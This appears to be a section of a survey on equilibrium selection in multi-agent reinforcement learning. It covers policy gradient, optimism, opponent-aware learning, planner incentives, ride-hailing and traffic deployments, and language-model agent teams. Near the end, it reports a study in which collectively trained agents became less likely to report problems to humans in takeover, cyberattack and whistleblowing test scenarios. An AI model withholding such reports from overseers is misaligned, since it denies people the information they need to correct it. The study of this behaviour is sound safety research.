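The hardness results in the last section concern worst cases. When the agents' interests are aligned closely enough, even simple learners without a central trainer reach an equilibrium. That equilibrium may still be a bad one, as when both players in the Stag Hunt end up foraging. Researchers have tried to prevent this by having agents update in turn, assume their partners will make the best choice, or anticipate how the others learn. A planner can also change the agents' incentives.

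### What ordinary policy gradient guarantees

In independent policy gradient, every agent moves its own policy in the direction that raises its own return, and all agents do so at once:

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}\big(\pi_i + \eta\,\nabla_{\pi_i} V_i(\pi)\big).$$

The projection turns the result back into valid probabilities. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, proved that this works in games with a single function $\Phi$ that tracks what any agent gains by changing its policy:

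$$\Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

In such a Markov potential game, the gradient of an agent's own return is also the gradient of $\Phi$ with respect to that agent's policy, so agents that each follow their own gradient jointly increase $\Phi$. They stop where no agent can improve its return with a small change to its policy. In these games, no large change by a single agent helps either, so the stopping point is a Nash equilibrium. Halving the permitted error takes up to 4 times as many steps with exact gradients and up to 64 times as many with gradients estimated from samples.

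A maximum of the potential function $\Phi$ need not be good for the agents. In the Stag Hunt of Leibo and colleagues, $\Phi$ can be 1 when both players do the same thing and 0 when they differ, so mutual hunting (a payoff of 4 each) and mutual foraging (1 each) both maximize it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $\Phi$ is the number of defectors, so a player increases it by defecting.

The peak the hunters reach depends on where they start. If they hunt with probabilities $p$ and $q$ and take small steps along exact gradients, they end up hunting when $p + q > 1$ and foraging when $p + q < 1$. The set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium is its basin of attraction. Here the two basins are equally large, so a random start is equally likely to lead to either equilibrium.

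*Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (Plank and Zhang, 2026) extends the guarantee to agents that each control a number and are penalized for being far from certain others. If both agents in every pair put the same weight on the distance between them, policy gradient converges to an equilibrium from any start, and the computation grows only linearly with the number of agents. Otherwise, the error grows in proportion to the asymmetry. The paper's assumptions rule out a second local optimum, but each agent still minimizes only its own cost. The potential function counts the distance between each pair once, while the agents' total cost counts it twice, so the agents put less effort into staying together than a planner minimizing total cost would want.

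*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) covers agents that get only noisy observations and cannot communicate. Each agent acts on its last few observations and actions. If old observations quickly lose relevance and no agent's actions affect another's state, the method finds an approximate equilibrium, and the resources it needs do not grow exponentially with the number of players.

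In games without a potential, the guarantees are local. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, call an equilibrium $\pi^*$ stable if the gradients lead back towards it from every nearby joint policy:

$$\langle v(\pi),\, \pi - \pi^* \rangle < 0,$$

where $v(\pi)$ lists all the agents' gradients. Agents that start close enough and take small enough steps then converge to $\pi^*$ with a probability as near to 1 as the designer likes. If the equilibrium involves no randomisation, a variant of the method reaches it exactly after finitely many steps, even with noisy gradients.

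Giannou and colleagues explain why the theorem generally needs its condition on the starting point. A game may have several equilibria, the policies may cycle forever, and an unlucky run of samples can carry the agents out of an equilibrium's basin of attraction. Mutual hunting and mutual foraging are both stable, so the theorem applies to both. To steer learners towards cooperation, a designer has to enlarge the basin of the better equilibrium or get the agents into it.

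### Taking turns

Simultaneous updates can hurt a team even when each agent correctly improves on its old policy. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two agents share the reward in the cell.

| | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 2 |
| **1** | 2 | −1 |

Suppose each agent plays 0 with probability 0.7, which gives the team 0.75 on average. Against such a partner, action 1 earns 1.1 on average and action 0 earns 0.6. If both agents update at the same time, they both switch to 1 and receive −1, the worst possible result. If agent 1 switches first and agent 2 responds to the new policy, agent 2 stays with 0 and the team gets 2.

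The general argument splits the advantage of a joint action (how much it beats the team's current average) into one term per agent:

$$A(a_1, a_2) = A_1(a_1) + A_2(a_1, a_2).$$

In the example, agent 1 gains $1.1 - 0.75 = 0.35$ by playing 1, and agent 2 then adds $2 - 1.1 = 0.9$ by playing 0. These gains sum to 1.25, the improvement from 0.75 to 2. If each agent in turn makes its own term positive, the joint action must improve. This holds in every shared-reward game and for any order of agents.

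*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) turned this idea into two actor-critic algorithms, HATRPO and HAPPO. They use the same random update order and small steps as MACPO, but not its safety limits. In HAPPO, an agent reuses recorded data by reweighting it. For example, if agent 1 has just raised the probability of its recorded action from 0.3 to 0.45, agent 2 multiplies the advantage of that step by 1.5.

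In the idealised version, the team's return never falls, and every joint policy that learning can converge to is a Nash equilibrium. *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (2022) extended both properties to the update rules that HATRPO and HAPPO actually use, though practical training still has to estimate the advantages from samples. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, algorithms of this family generally beat their simultaneous counterparts when the agents had different abilities or roles, and their lead grew as the agents differed more. The two kinds performed about equally on StarCraft tasks with mostly similar agents.

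Separate policies also matter. If the two agents in the example had to share one policy, as agents do in most mean-field methods, their best option would be to play 0 with probability 0.6, which would earn 0.8 instead of 2.

Taking turns prevents collisions between updates, but it does not select the best equilibrium. If the players of the climbing game start by playing randomly and take turns switching to their best replies, they still move through c to (b, b), where the payoff is 7 instead of 11.

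### One coordinator and a thousand robots

Updating thousands of agents one after another would be slow. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) reduces the problem to two players that take turns updating. One is a coordinator, such as a warehouse dispatcher, and the other represents $n$ identical robots that all follow the same policy. At each step, the coordinator sees only $k$ randomly chosen robots, and each robot sees only its own state and the coordinator's. The coordinator and robots all share one reward.

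The coordinator first learns a good response to the robots' current policy in a simulated system with only $k$ robots. Then the robots learn a good response to the coordinator. The algorithm accepts a new policy only if it raises the estimated return by more than a set tolerance, and stops when an update makes no clear difference. It reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium whose error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, however large $n$ is.

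In a simulation with 1,000 robots in five zones, the dispatcher chose which zone to prioritize, and robots earned the most there. Rewards generally rose with $k$, the number of sampled robots. The dispatcher picked the most crowded zone more than twice as often with $k = 35$ as with $k = 1$. A version with neural networks and continuous positions gave similar results for 500 robots.

The error the theorem allows is far too large to explain these results. With the simulation's discount factor of 0.95 and $k = 50$, it is about 760 times the largest possible one-step reward, while no return can exceed 20 times that reward. Anand and Karmarkar present the simulation as a test of the trend in $k$, not of the constants.

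They also describe the solution as a local optimum. For example, suppose the reward is 5 when the dispatcher prioritizes zone 1 and the robots are there, 10 when both choose zone 2, and 0 when they choose different zones. If both are currently choosing zone 1, the reward falls to 0 if the dispatcher switches alone or if all the robots move together without the dispatcher. The algorithm then stops at half the possible reward.

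### Expecting the best of partners

A different method changes what agents assume about each other. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) starts from a Stag Hunt in which two foragers get 2 each and the other payoffs are the same as before. As in the climbing game, the cooperative action looks worse when the partner still acts almost at random. With such a partner, hunting is worth about 2 on average and foraging about 2.5, so ordinary policy gradient leads both players to forage.

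Pareto Actor-Critic evaluates each action as if the partners would respond with whatever is best for the agent:

$$\pi_{-i}^{+} \in \arg\max_{a_{-i}}\, Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

Hunting is then worth 4 and foraging 3, whatever the partner is doing, so the agent learns to hunt. The actor follows the usual policy gradient with these optimistic values. The critic learns from what actually happened, but its estimate of future rewards also assumes ideal partners. Because the critic keeps a separate average for every joint action, lucky rewards don't inflate its estimates as they did for the optimistic learners of the 2000s.

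Pareto Actor-Critic found the best equilibrium in all 21 distinct two-player, two-action games without conflict of interest, and in versions of the climbing game with two and three players. In a foraging task, agents earned 1 for collecting food together and lost 0.6 for each failed attempt. With two agents, only Pareto Actor-Critic and a variant of it, out of nine algorithms, earned much more than zero.

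Pareto Actor-Critic's success in the Penalty game is hard to explain. The game has two equally good equilibria, and the agents receive a penalty of 100 if they choose actions from different ones. The optimistic values are the same for both equilibria, so they don't help the agents choose the same one. A Q-learning method with the same optimism failed to coordinate the agents.

Optimism is reasonable only in no-conflict games, where all agents like the same joint policies best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent does best when it defects and the other cooperates, so an optimistic agent defects. At the junction where the first vehicle to go earns 2 and the one that waits earns 1, each optimistic driver expects the other to wait, so both go and earn nothing.

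Optimism also hurts performance during training. In a task where two agents had to push a boulder together, Pareto Actor-Critic had negative returns for the first half of training because its agents kept attempting joint pushes that failed. If such failures would cause real collisions, the agents should be trained in a simulator.

The critic must also check every combination of the other agents' actions, which is practical only for small teams. A variant that needs less computation adds up values for pairs of agents instead, and it ran on StarCraft tasks with seven and nine agents. However, these tasks had no trap that required optimism to avoid. In the three-player climbing game, where the best reward requires all three agents, the pairwise variant reached a worse equilibrium. The pairwise assumption behind MF-Q has the same weakness.

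### Anticipating how others learn

An agent can also take into account that its partners are learning. LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, has each agent maximise its return after the partner's next update. If the players' policies are single numbers $x$ and $y$, player 1 follows

$$\partial_x V_1 + \eta\,\big(\partial_y V_1\big)\big(\partial_x \partial_y V_2\big).$$

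The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the correction, $\partial_y V_1$ measures how much the partner's policy affects player 1, and $\partial_x \partial_y V_2$ measures how much player 1's policy changes the direction in which the partner learns. The constant $\eta$ is the partner's step size.

In the Stag Hunt of Leibo and colleagues, this becomes

$$(2q - 1) + \eta\,(2 + 2p)\cdot 2 .$$

If both players hunt with probability 0.4, the ordinary gradient is −0.2, and both drift towards foraging. With $\eta = 0.1$, the correction adds 0.56 to the gradient, and they move towards hunting. Player 1 hunts more because this will teach its partner to hunt. If both players anticipate each other's learning and start with the same probability of hunting, they end up hunting whenever that probability is above 0.25, rather than the 0.5 needed without anticipation.

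In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the correction is zero. Defecting earns the partner 1 more than cooperating whatever player 1 does, so player 1 cannot change what the partner learns. Anticipation can help only if the game is repeated and players remember past moves, because then a player can make cooperating more rewarding for its partner than defecting.

LOLA needs information about its partner's rewards to anticipate the partner's learning, so it is not an uncoupled rule in the sense of Hart and Mas-Colell, and their impossibility theorem does not apply to it. Convergence is still not guaranteed, and several later versions aimed to make LOLA more stable and consistent.

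### Shaping first, then cooling

Meta-MAPG, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks several updates ahead and includes the agent's own future learning. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, examined whether it helps learners enter the basin of the better equilibrium. They write the update for all the agents' policy parameters $\phi$ as

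$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \alpha\big[v(\phi) + \lambda\,(M^{\text{own}} + M^{\text{peer}})\big].$$

Here $v(\phi)$ is the ordinary policy gradient. The own-learning term $M^{\text{own}}$ captures how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates, the peer-learning term $M^{\text{peer}}$ captures how that policy affects the other agents' later updates, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of both terms.

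Unlike the own-learning term, the peer-learning term generally does not vanish at a Nash equilibrium. It can therefore move learners between basins, but agents that keep using it may settle slightly away from any equilibrium of the original game. To avoid this, Shcherbinin and colleagues keep $\lambda$ well above zero until the agents should be in the right basin, then switch it off or reduce it towards zero. Ordinary policy gradient then takes over, with the local guarantee of Giannou and colleagues.

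In the Stag Hunt, ordinary policy gradient led to cooperation from 27.0% of 441 starting points on a grid, and Meta-MAPG from 42.6%. The gains were concentrated near the boundary between the basins, and no starting point did worse with Meta-MAPG. The table gives the share of 100 runs that ended in cooperation.

| Method | Stag Hunt | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
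| With own-learning term only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning term only | 42% | 32% |
| Full Meta-MAPG | 42% | 37% |

The peer-learning term accounts for the whole effect in the Stag Hunt and most or all of it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the gap between 32% and 37% is within the margin of error. Ordinary policy gradient stayed at 27.2% when its steps were scaled up to match, so larger updates do not explain the gain. Strengthening the correction to $\lambda = 5$ raised success in the Stag Hunt to 62.8%, but most runs at the standard setting ended in mutual defection or foraging.

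Cooling made no measurable difference. In a separate set of 80 runs, 42.5% resulted in cooperation with cooling and 41.25% without it, so its value here is theoretical.

The theory covers less than the experiments suggest. It proves that the correction can enlarge the region where convergence is guaranteed, which is only part of the true basin. The proof requires the correction to pull back more strongly the further the agents are from the target, but the experiment measured whether the correction points towards cooperation, which it nearly always did. In the LOLA example above, the correction points towards hunting everywhere but fails the formal condition because it grows as the players approach the target. The proof also assumes that each equilibrium lies at finite parameter values, while the tested Stag Hunt policies only approach pure hunting as their parameters go to infinity.

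The results with neural networks were much weaker. In a cooking game for two agents, the version with only the peer-learning term had the highest average score, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for the ordinary method. But one of its 25 runs scored 117, which was 98% of that version's total, and the median was zero for every method. None of the 25 runs with cooling learned the task. The methods did not differ reliably on three other tasks with two or three agents, and in a neural version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma every method ended in mutual defection.

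### Why anticipation fades in a crowd

All these tests of anticipation involved two or three agents. The correction gets weaker in a large population. Each other agent has an effect of order $1/N$ on a given agent's reward, and that agent has an effect of order $1/N$ on how each of the others learns. The correction sums the product of these two effects over $N$ agents, so it is of order $1/N$.

The effort example from the section on selfish and cooperative solutions makes this concrete. Agent $i$ earns $a_i(1-m) - a_i^2/2$, where $m$ is the average effort. The LOLA correction to its gradient is

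$$\eta\,\frac{N-1}{N^2}\,a_i .$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, this is about 0.05 for two agents and 0.00025 for a thousand. An agent that estimates its gradient from noisy samples would also need on the order of $N^2$ samples to detect an effect of size $1/N$. In the mean-field limit, the correction disappears and the agents return to the selfish equilibrium.

The correction's sign is just as important. It is positive, so anticipation makes the agents work harder, although cooperation requires them to work less. Each agent has learned that the others will cut their effort if it increases its own. With two agents, effort rises from 0.40 to 0.42 and the payoff drops from 0.160 to 0.155 each. Anticipation helps in the Stag Hunt, where one player's cooperation encourages the other's, but it can make things worse where one agent's restraint encourages others to take more, as in fishing or traffic.

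Influence does not always shrink as the population grows. If agents interact only with four neighbours on a grid, each makes up a quarter of what its neighbour responds to, however large the grid is. A company that runs a tenth of a city's vehicles can change its policy and shift the average by a tenth of that change. A planner has even more influence, because it can change every agent's payoff directly.

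### Changing the incentives

A planner needs only a temporary subsidy to get a population playing the Stag Hunt to hunt. If hunters receive an extra 1.1, hunting beats foraging even against a partner who always forages, so self-interested learners will all end up hunting. The planner can then stop paying, because hunting is an equilibrium of the original game. The planner can spend less by promising the 1.1 only to those who hunt alone. Hunting is still the better choice against any partner, and the planner pays nothing once everyone hunts.

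In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same subsidy for cooperating also works, but the planner has to keep paying it because one-shot players return to defecting as soon as the payments stop. A temporary incentive can only select among a game's existing equilibria, not create a lasting new one, so shaping and then cooling cannot help in a game whose only equilibrium is bad.

Crowding problems such as the effort example also need a permanent charge. The planner has to know the cooperative solution to set the charge of 1/3 directly, as in the earlier section. A planner who can observe the average effort $m$ can instead keep adjusting the charge until it equals $m$, the harm that one more unit of effort does to the others. The two are equal at the same level of 1/3.

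The speed of the adjustment matters. If the charge follows the average immediately, an agent's best response becomes $1 - 2m$, and the error doubles and changes sign each round. From an average of 0.3, the population jumps to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.6. If the planner instead lets the agents settle after each change and then moves the charge a tenth of the way towards the observed average, the charge's distance from 1/3 shrinks by 15% each round. The agents must also use a learning rule that converges, such as responding to the average of past rounds.

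This example has one state and a known formula for the harm. In a city or a fishery, much of the harm comes later, so a planner would need something like Cheng and colleagues' critic, which estimates how an agent's action affects the others' future returns. The planner also has to choose which equilibrium to aim for. At the junction, either vehicle could go first, and each driver prefers a different equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues leave this choice outside their method and note that total welfare, fairness and robustness can favour different equilibria.

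Designers can also change rewards only during training. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents with conflicting interests, whose policy gradients can cycle without converging. The method penalizes each agent for deviating from a shared reference plan, with weight $\rho$. In linear-quadratic games, a large enough $\rho$ provably makes learning converge from nearby starting points, even if the plan is not an equilibrium. In one numerical example, $\rho = 0.001$ was enough.

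A heavier weight makes learning more stable but pulls the result away from the true equilibrium. The agents end up roughly $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the way from the equilibrium to the plan, or about 9% when $\rho = 0.1$. For more complicated games, the algorithm builds a simplified linear-quadratic game around the agents' current behaviour, solves it and uses its equilibrium as the plan. In tests with vehicle platoons and a six-player basketball formation, agents learned faster and more steadily than with existing methods. The plan makes all the agents aim for the same equilibrium, but that equilibrium need not be the cooperative one, because the plan comes from a game between selfish players.

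## By 2026: What has been tried on real fleets, roads and teams of language-model agents

Nearly all the experiments on the methods in earlier sections ran in simulators, and many used grid games. There is much less evidence from real fleets and roads. Companies now also use reinforcement learning to train teams of language-model agents for research and software work. In the two cases below that reached a public road or ordinary users, the designers avoided simultaneous learning by training one policy at a time.

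### Dispatching ride-hailing drivers

A ride-hailing company has to decide which driver serves which passenger. In *Efficient Ridesharing Order Dispatching with Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2019) treated every driver as an agent that picks a nearby order. Several of the researchers worked at the Chinese company DiDi, which supplied the data.

Their algorithm, cooperative order dispatching (COD), is a mean-field actor-critic. The actor scores each open order by its origin and destination, so it can handle a changing list of orders. The critic also receives a summary of the neighbourhood, the number of arriving drivers divided by the number of available orders, instead of the mean action used in 2018. If two drivers arrive where three passengers are waiting, this ratio is 2/3. Only training requires the ratio, so each car could run its actor alone.

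A driver's reward is

$$r_i = \text{fare} + \alpha_1\,(\text{demand} - \text{supply at the destination}) - \alpha_2\,(\text{pick-up distance}).$$

The middle term discourages drivers from taking an expensive trip to a suburb that already has too many cars. It works like the charge in the effort example, which made selfish agents account for crowding. But Li and colleagues chose $\alpha_1$ to make the terms similar in size, not to match the harm each extra driver does to the others, so we can't predict from theory that the drivers will reach the social optimum.

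The first simulator divided a city into hexagons, had about 7,000 drivers, and drew its orders from three weeks of DiDi records. The table compares each method with random dispatch.

| Method | Total fares | Share of orders served |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trips first | −4.6% | +3.2% |
| Highest fares first | +4.8% | −6.2% |
| Independent learners | +6.3% | +4.7% |
| COD | +7.8% | +5.4% |

The second simulator was more realistic, with exact locations and passengers who might cancel. In it, COD was compared with a central algorithm that minimises pick-up distances. COD earned 0.32% more if cancellations are ignored and 0.06% more if they are counted, but its drivers took about 5% longer to arrive. Li and colleagues give no margin of error, so COD may have had no real advantage.

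Another experiment gave every driver the average income as a reward, which would align all interests. Total fares were 0.4% lower than under random dispatch, whereas rewarding drivers with their own income plus the destination term raised fares by 3.0%. With thousands of drivers, one driver's choice barely changes the average, so the agents had almost nothing to learn from.

The convergence proof for COD has the same contradictory requirements for the temperature as the proof for MF-Q. In the experiments the temperature fell from 1 to 0.01.

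Li and colleagues report no live trial. Their simulated drivers started and stopped work as in the historical data, regardless of their earnings, and always followed the policy. Real drivers receive the fare but not the reward's destination term, and the study cannot show whether they would accept the same orders. Like the simulated repositioning of vehicles in Shenzhen, it provides evidence about a fleet that a planner controls, but not about people who pursue their own interests.

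### A hundred cars on a motorway

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research project put 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to try to smooth out stop-and-go waves. These jams form without any obstacle when drivers brake and accelerate in turn.

*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes an earlier experiment on a ring road, which showed that a single car can stop a traffic wave. A human first drove the car among 20 others, and a wave formed that became stable after about 90 seconds. The wave died out soon after the car's automatic control came on, and returned when a human took over again.

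The motorway test had two layers of control, according to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024). A central planner sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile network, and a controller in each car adjusted its speed using the car's own sensors. The cars did not communicate with one another. Much of the planner's data came from a commercial traffic service and was about three minutes old and averaged over stretches of 500 to 800 metres. A wave that moves backwards at 15 kilometres per hour travels 750 metres in three minutes, so the planner could locate jams roughly but could not time a car's braking.

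In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) trained the controllers in simulations that each contained only one automated car. A line of simulated human drivers followed it, and a car in front replayed a speed record from Interstate 24. The simulated humans used a fixed formula that set acceleration from a car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference in their speeds. Because only the automated car was learning, it faced an ordinary single-agent problem without non-stationarity. The cars on the motorway then ran policies trained beforehand.

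Jang and colleagues simulated eight automated cars in one lane, each with 24 human drivers behind it, to check how copies of a policy behave together. A single lane leaves out drivers who cut into the gap that a smoothing car opens, so *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a model of lane changes fitted to data.

The project's controllers overrode the factory adaptive cruise control to an extent that depended on the make of car. In some cars they requested acceleration or torque directly. In others they only selected the cruise control's settings, so the factory system still controlled how hard the car accelerated or braked. This second arrangement resembles a safety filter, because the learned policy can affect the brakes only through a separate system, but it comes with no proof of safety.

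Cameras along the motorway recorded every vehicle. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, 2023) found from these recordings that one automated car in one of the four lanes reduced both the swings in speed and the differences in speed between vehicles. The car used a hand-designed controller, so the result is evidence for traffic smoothing but not for reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues also discuss smoothing by the learned controllers, in simulation and on the road. The fleet ran several algorithms in the same traffic, which makes the effect of each one harder to isolate.

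The test shows that a few cars can help drivers who don't try to coordinate with them. The project chose how its cars drove, so the test cannot show whether private owners would accept a larger gap to benefit the people behind. It also cannot establish that the controllers are safe. The fleet drove 22,752 miles, and even if it had no crashes over that distance, the result would be consistent with a true rate of one crash every 7,600 miles, which is far higher than that of human drivers.

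*A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (2025) cites a 2024 field deployment of variable speed limits that used multi-agent reinforcement learning.

### Training one model and freezing its helpers

A language-model agent can split a large task into parts and give them to other agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes one such system, Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator writes the subtasks and helpers carry them out in parallel. Moonshot released Agent Swarm as a research preview with up to 100 helpers and 1,500 coordinated steps, according to Kimi's announcement.

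Reinforcement learning changes only the orchestrator. The helpers are fixed earlier versions of the model, and the training treats their reports as observations of the environment. Moonshot's researchers did this to avoid unstable training and the problem of assigning credit, since whether the final answer is correct does not show which helpers worked well.

Freezing the helpers fits the theory of simultaneous learning because it removes the non-stationarity, except for one planned change when training moves from small helpers to larger ones. However, no convergence proof covers a neural network of this size.

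The disadvantage is that the orchestrator can learn only a best response to its current helpers. As in the climbing game, they may be unable to reach the best joint solution unless the orchestrator and the helpers both change.

The orchestrator's reward during training is

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The first term is a bonus for creating helpers. It counters what the researchers call serial collapse, a local optimum in which the orchestrator does everything itself. This bonus alone would encourage the orchestrator to create helpers with nothing useful to do, so the middle term rewards subtasks that the helpers finish. The last term measures success at the task. The weights on the first two terms fall to zero during training, so the bonus works like the temporary subsidy in the Stag Hunt. Afterwards, the orchestrator has a reason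 to keep delegating only if delegation improves results.

Training also limits the number of steps on the longest parallel branch instead of the total. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three helpers, which need 10, 10 and 40 steps, the count is 41. Dividing the same work evenly among the helpers reduces it to 21.

Other designers freeze the main model and train a helper, as *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes, so again only one side learns. For example, a search agent's reward can be how much more accurate the main model is with the agent's documents than with documents from a simple search. This difference measures the helper's own contribution.

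### Teams that learn together

More recent systems train all their agents at once. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains a main agent and its helpers on complete runs of research tasks, and credits each helper according to how much its report contributed.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, showed that a team of language-model agents can learn without any individual credit. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. All of them use the same network weights $\theta$. Everything they write receives the same advantage $A$, which depends on the team's total reward. In simplified form, the update follows

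$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[A \sum_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid c_{i,t})\Big],$$

where $c_{i,t}$ is everything agent $i$ has in its context at step $t$, including its role.

Training agents with one set of weights and one reward is close to single-agent learning, since the formula is the ordinary policy gradient for a single learner that acts in up to nine places. The agents' interests cannot conflict during training, and no agent has to adapt to partners that change separately. The learner can still end up at a poor local optimum, and the reward is a noisy signal of each agent's contribution. If nine agents contribute equally and independently to the variation in the team's reward, each accounts for a ninth of it. Under the same assumption, each of 7,000 drivers would account for 1/7,000, which may be why a common reward works for a small team but failed in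 the dispatch simulator.

Agents that share weights can still behave differently. In the two-agent example from the last section, a shared policy whose instructions include a role can play 1 in one role and 0 in the other, and the team earns the full 2 instead of 0.8. Avalon-M1's specialists likewise behave differently because their roles and histories differ.

Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%. Two other models did worse in the same team setup than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, which suggests that models gain little from a message board they have not learned to use.

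*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) describes a joint training method that teaches debating agents different roles, because agents that only receive prompts tend to become redundant. Another joint training method, LangMARL, assigns credit and makes improvements in words instead of changing numerical weights. Most such projects concern reasoning or software.

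### How much a team adds

A team usually does more computation than a single agent, so a higher score does not prove that its members cooperate well. On a benchmark of olympiad proofs, the trained Avalon-M1 model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% as a team. But across benchmarks, a single agent that could write as much text as the team recovered about four fifths of the team's gain. Eight independent agents, with a selector to choose the best answer, scored about as well as the team. The team's clearest advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues calculated that it needed about a third of the time the single agent took and just over half the time the eight independent agents took.

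Agent Swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, compared with 60.6% for a single Kimi K2.5 agent. A single agent that cleared its history when its context window filled up scored 74.9%, so most of the gap came from how the agent managed its memory.

In coding, the benefit of adding helper agents appears to be shrinking. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that helpers added a small gain at several times the cost. On one hard task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the hidden tests alone and 77% with helpers. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and helpers added only 2 points. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title.

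### Cooperation inside the team and reports to people outside

Zarov and colleagues also tested whether collective training affects safety. No agent took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at every stage of training at least 99% of agents in an engineer's role refused to sign a falsified safety report. But the agents became less likely to report problems to humans. This decline persisted in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, while in the third, on whistleblowing, reporting fell midway through training and then recovered.

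The researchers suspect that this happened because training never rewarded reports to people outside the team, but they did not isolate the cause, and long reinforcement learning might have had the same effect on a single agent. If they are right, the team resembles the cooperating fishers, whose social optimum left out the people who buy the fish. A shared reward also did not make the agents cooperative in general. In separate tests of collective action, cooperation depended on incentives and enforcement and did not improve uniformly with training.

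The Agent Swarm results measure accuracy and speed, so they do not show whether the orchestrator would detect or report a helper that did something harmful.

### Why these teams do without a mean field

Neither Moonshot's training method nor Avalon-M1's replaces the other agents with an average. Both have few enough agents to handle individually, and each agent's identity matters, because an orchestrator has to track which helper found which fact and a programmer agent has to receive the message about the bug in its own code.

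Zarov and colleagues mention that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. No agent can read everything that 10,000 others write, so each needs some kind of summary. A summary showing the share of agents working on each part of a proof could help a new agent choose where to start, but it would not include the steps already proved.
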